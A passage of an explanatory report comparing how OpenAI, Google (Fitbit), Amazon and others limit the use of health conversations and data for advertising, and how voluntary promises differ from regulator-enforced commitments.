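SE Ranking, which sells software for tracking advertisements, found them on 28.69% of the healthcare prompts it sent to ChatGPT in the United States on 23 July, only slightly above the rate of 25.94% across all 50,006 prompts. This is good evidence that OpenAI does not keep advertising away from everything related to health, but not that advertisements appeared in the personal conversations OpenAI says it protects. As Search Engine Journal points out, the healthcare prompts were commercial queries that SE Ranking had classified under healthcare, and the company did not publish the list. They might include a question about the price of an electric toothbrush.

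The same report compared ChatGPT's rate with a rate of 2.64% for healthcare queries in Google's AI Mode. SE Ranking had collected the Google results 23 days earlier, using different queries chosen because they triggered advertisements on Google. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which company is more careful.

Advertisers cannot check the ban either, because OpenAI gives them totals for views and clicks but no information about the conversations. This protects users' privacy, but it means only OpenAI can see every placement. Outsiders could still test the ban by comparing the advertisements shown in matched conversations that state an illness, imply one or mention none. This would be easier than the cough experiment on an Echo, since ChatGPT's advertisements are visible and labelled.

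### OpenAI's reasons and its critics

OpenAI describes the April change as more precise, and a blanket ban does exclude some harmless advertising, such as a fitness app shown to someone asking about running. The company also says that advertisements run on separate systems from the chat model and do not influence its answers. If so, ChatGPT differs from the sponsored assistants in the earlier experiments, whose answers favoured the sponsor.

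The separation applies to the answer but not to the choice of advertisement. OpenAI chooses from eligible advertisements using factors that include relevance and bids, and it can also use past chats and memories if personalisation is on. The separation would be harder to maintain in an assistant that speaks, because it cannot put the advertisement in a box below its answer.

A former OpenAI researcher, who resigned after the company announced the launch of advertisements, objected that people confide medical fears to ChatGPT. AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were* quotes her warning that this creates a potential for manipulation "in ways we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent". She did not claim that OpenAI was already manipulating people. Keeping advertisements out of sensitive conversations partly answers her objection. OpenAI would answer it more fully by also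 ruling out the use of those conversations to choose advertisements elsewhere, which its placement rules do not address.

Others doubt that the rules will last under financial pressure. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) notes that in 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling". It links his change of course to internal documents that projected a $14 billion loss by the end of 2026. OpenAI reportedly expects $2.5 billion in advertising revenue in 2026 and aims for $100 billion by 2030, according to Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers that its ads are for the* good of humanity.

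A fortyfold increase in four years would give OpenAI more reason to admit the categories it now excludes. The agency Havas told Marketing Brew that it had been "pushing" OpenAI to admit pharmaceutical brands, and that OpenAI seemed open to discussing further opportunities. So far, OpenAI has kept drug makers out and added protection for personal health conversations, so not all of its changes have favoured advertisers.

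### Google's binding commitments on Fitbit data

Google made a similar promise about Fitbit, the maker of fitness trackers, and a regulator later made it binding. When Google announced in November 2019 that it would buy the company, it said it would not use Fitbit health and wellness data for Google advertisements. 9to5Google (2020) reports that Google offered regulators a binding version in July 2020, hoping to avoid a long investigation. The investigation went ahead, and the European Commission approved the purchase on 17 December 2020 on condition that Google kept a set of commitments.

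Under the commitments attached to the European Commission's decision, Google may not use Fitbit users' body measurements, or location data from their exercise, "in or for Google Ads". It must store this data separately from anything its advertising services can access, restrict who can open it, and log which employees and programs do. These technical controls are like those described earlier, except that someone outside Google checks them.

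A monitoring trustee audits the system every six months and reports to the Commission. Google proposes and pays the trustee, but the trustee must be independent and the Commission must approve the choice. In January 2021 the Commission approved the London branch of ING Bank as trustee, according to the European Commission's *Monitoring Trustee in Case M.9660* (2021). The commitments also require a technical expert. The trustee can examine Google's records and interview its staff.

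The commitments last until December 2030, but the Commission can extend the advertising commitments by up to ten years. Only the Commission can waive or change the commitments early, and only at Google's request and in exceptional circumstances. If Google broke the advertising commitments, the merger approval would no longer apply, and the Commission could also fine Google up to 10% of its annual turnover.

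The commitments cover both the measurements and data derived from them, so if Google inferred from someone's heart rate that she was ill, it could not use that inference for advertising. They are broader than a promise that covers only recordings or "raw audio".

But the data must come from the companies' own wearables, scales or other Fitbit devices, or from manual entries in their health apps, so a cough that a Google speaker picks up is not included. The rule also doesn't cover users outside the European Economic Area and the UK. It applies only to advertising services, so it would probably not stop Google from using signs of poor sleep to suggest its own health subscription. Users in the covered countries can separately refuse to let other Google services, such as Google Assistant, use their data.

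The Commission's reasons for acting partly explain these gaps. It worried that Fitbit's data would make it harder for rivals to compete with Google in advertising, and it considered the privacy concerns outside its merger powers, according to its *Mergers* (2020). Privacy International, a campaign group, welcomed the commitments but wanted the Commission to block the purchase. Blocking it would have kept the health data and the advertising business under separate owners, with no need for a trustee or an expiry date.

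In 2026 Google extended the promise to its new Google Health app, according to Finance.ua's *Персональний тренер у кишені*. Google plans to bring its health coach to the Apple Watch and other companies' devices. Apple Watch sensor data does not appear to meet the definition in the binding commitments, so only Google's promise and general privacy law would protect it.

### What Amazon and other companies have promised

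Amazon promised more about its Halo band than about Alexa. In August 2020, it told VentureBeat that it did not use Halo health data for "marketing, product recommendations, or advertising". Its 2018 statement about voice recordings had not ruled out product recommendations. Halo's business model supported the promise, since Amazon sold the band and charged about $4 a month for access to all its features, according to Mozilla's *Amazon Halo Band*.

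The promise left open what counted as health data. Amazon's *Halo Privacy Whitepaper* (2020) gives examples such as heart rate, sleep scores and body fat, and Mozilla noted that Amazon did not address how it could use inferences. The promise might therefore not have covered a label that marked someone as sounding sad. GeekWire reports that the phone analysed speech samples and then deleted them, and that the audio never went to the cloud, which did limit the risk. Amazon discontinued Halo in 2023.

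In a review of another Halo device, Mozilla observed that Amazon can profit from personal data without selling it, by using it to sell more goods. A promise not to sell health data, which many companies make, would therefore not stop Amazon from using that data to offer its own cough drops, but the promise about product recommendations would.

When Amazon bought the clinic chain One Medical in 2023, it said it would not share patients' health information outside One Medical to market other Amazon products without the patients' clear permission. American medical privacy law generally requires such permission anyway. Neither the promise nor the law covers a cough that an Echo picks up at home.

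Some AI companies have refused advertising. In February 2026, Search Engine Journal reported that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, was marketing its refusal to carry advertisements, while Google was running advertisements in search summaries but holding off on them in its standalone assistant. A company that holds off promises less than one that refuses, because it can start later. A company that refuses advertisements could still take commissions on sales unless it ruled those out too.

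### Changing a promise and breaking one

| Promise | Who can change it | Who checks it | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ban on advertising in sensitive health conversations | OpenAI | Mainly OpenAI | Lost trust and possible legal action |
| Google's Fitbit commitments | The European Commission, until they expire | A trustee, every six months | Fines and loss of merger approval |
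| Google's promise for other data in its health app | Google | Mainly Google | Lost trust and possible legal action |
| Amazon's promise about Halo data | Amazon | Mainly Amazon | Lost trust and possible legal action |
| Anthropic's refusal to carry advertisements | Anthropic | Anyone using Claude | Lost trust and an awkward marketing problem |

A promise to carry no advertisements is unusually easy to check, because any user who saw an advertisement could take a screenshot. By contrast, nobody outside Amazon could have seen whether Halo data affected its product recommendations. Users can therefore best enforce the simplest promise, to carry no advertisements, because they can leave if they see one.

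Breaking a voluntary promise can have legal consequences. The FTC's cases against GoodRx and BetterHelp relied on what those companies had told their users. But the payments are often small for a large company. Google and Flo Health, which makes a period-tracking app, paid $56 million to settle a privacy lawsuit, according to TechRadar's *'Google Health Coach onboarding incorporates explicit consent'*. AdExchanger reports that Google's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $127.6 billion, or about $58 million an hour.

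Penalties can grow much larger once a regulator has turned a promise into an order. Facebook settled with the FTC over its privacy promises in 2011. In 2019, after data on up to 87 million users had reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook for violating the order from that settlement.

A company risks far less by changing a voluntary promise than by breaking it. OpenAI revised its policies seven times in eight months without needing anyone's approval. A company that wanted its promise to last could put it in customers' contracts, name an outside auditor and commit to a long notice period before any change. It could also accept a legal duty of loyalty, so that a court could judge whether a new rule served its users.

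### People who cannot pay

OpenAI defends advertising mainly on the grounds that it funds access for people who would otherwise get less. Samantha Jacobson, who works on its advertising partnerships, told an industry audience in October that "not everyone's going to be able to" pay for ChatGPT. Digiday's *OpenAI builds offerings on consent as it expands ChatGPT ads to Europe* cites a report that about 35 million of ChatGPT's 900 million users, or about 4%, had Plus or Pro subscriptions, which carry no advertisements. Allowing only subscriptions to fund assistants could leave most of the other users with a worse service or none.

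This is a serious argument for advertising in general, but a much weaker one for advertising in health conversations. If OpenAI earned its expected $2.5 billion from the other 865 million users, it would receive about $3 a year from each. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of this came from health conversations. Excluding them would cost OpenAI about 30 cents per user per year, and advertisements in other conversations would still pay for the health answers.

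The exclusion would cost more if OpenAI reached its 2030 target of $100 billion. With the same number of users, that would be about $116 each, and a tenth of that is nearly $12. OpenAI could also reply that each exclusion looks affordable by itself, but that health, grief, debt and legal trouble together make up many of the conversations in which people most want help.

A ban can also deprive people of useful information. Someone with no regular doctor, for example, might want to know about a nearby urgent care clinic. But the chatbot could mention the clinic in its ordinary answer without being paid to, and would then be less likely to favor whichever clinic has the largest advertising budget.

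Clara Westbrook, a privacy lawyer, told Digiday that users of the basic plans may feel pressured to pay if they don't want their data used for advertising. OpenAI offers a free version without advertisements, but it allows fewer messages and leaves out some tools, such as image generation. Wealthier people can therefore avoid the risk of an advertiser profiting from their illness more easily than poorer people, who may also be less able to afford a bad purchase. The free service could keep its advertisements but exclude them from every conversation about a user's health, including minor illnesses such as colds. This would reduce the inequality while preserving most of the money that pays for access.
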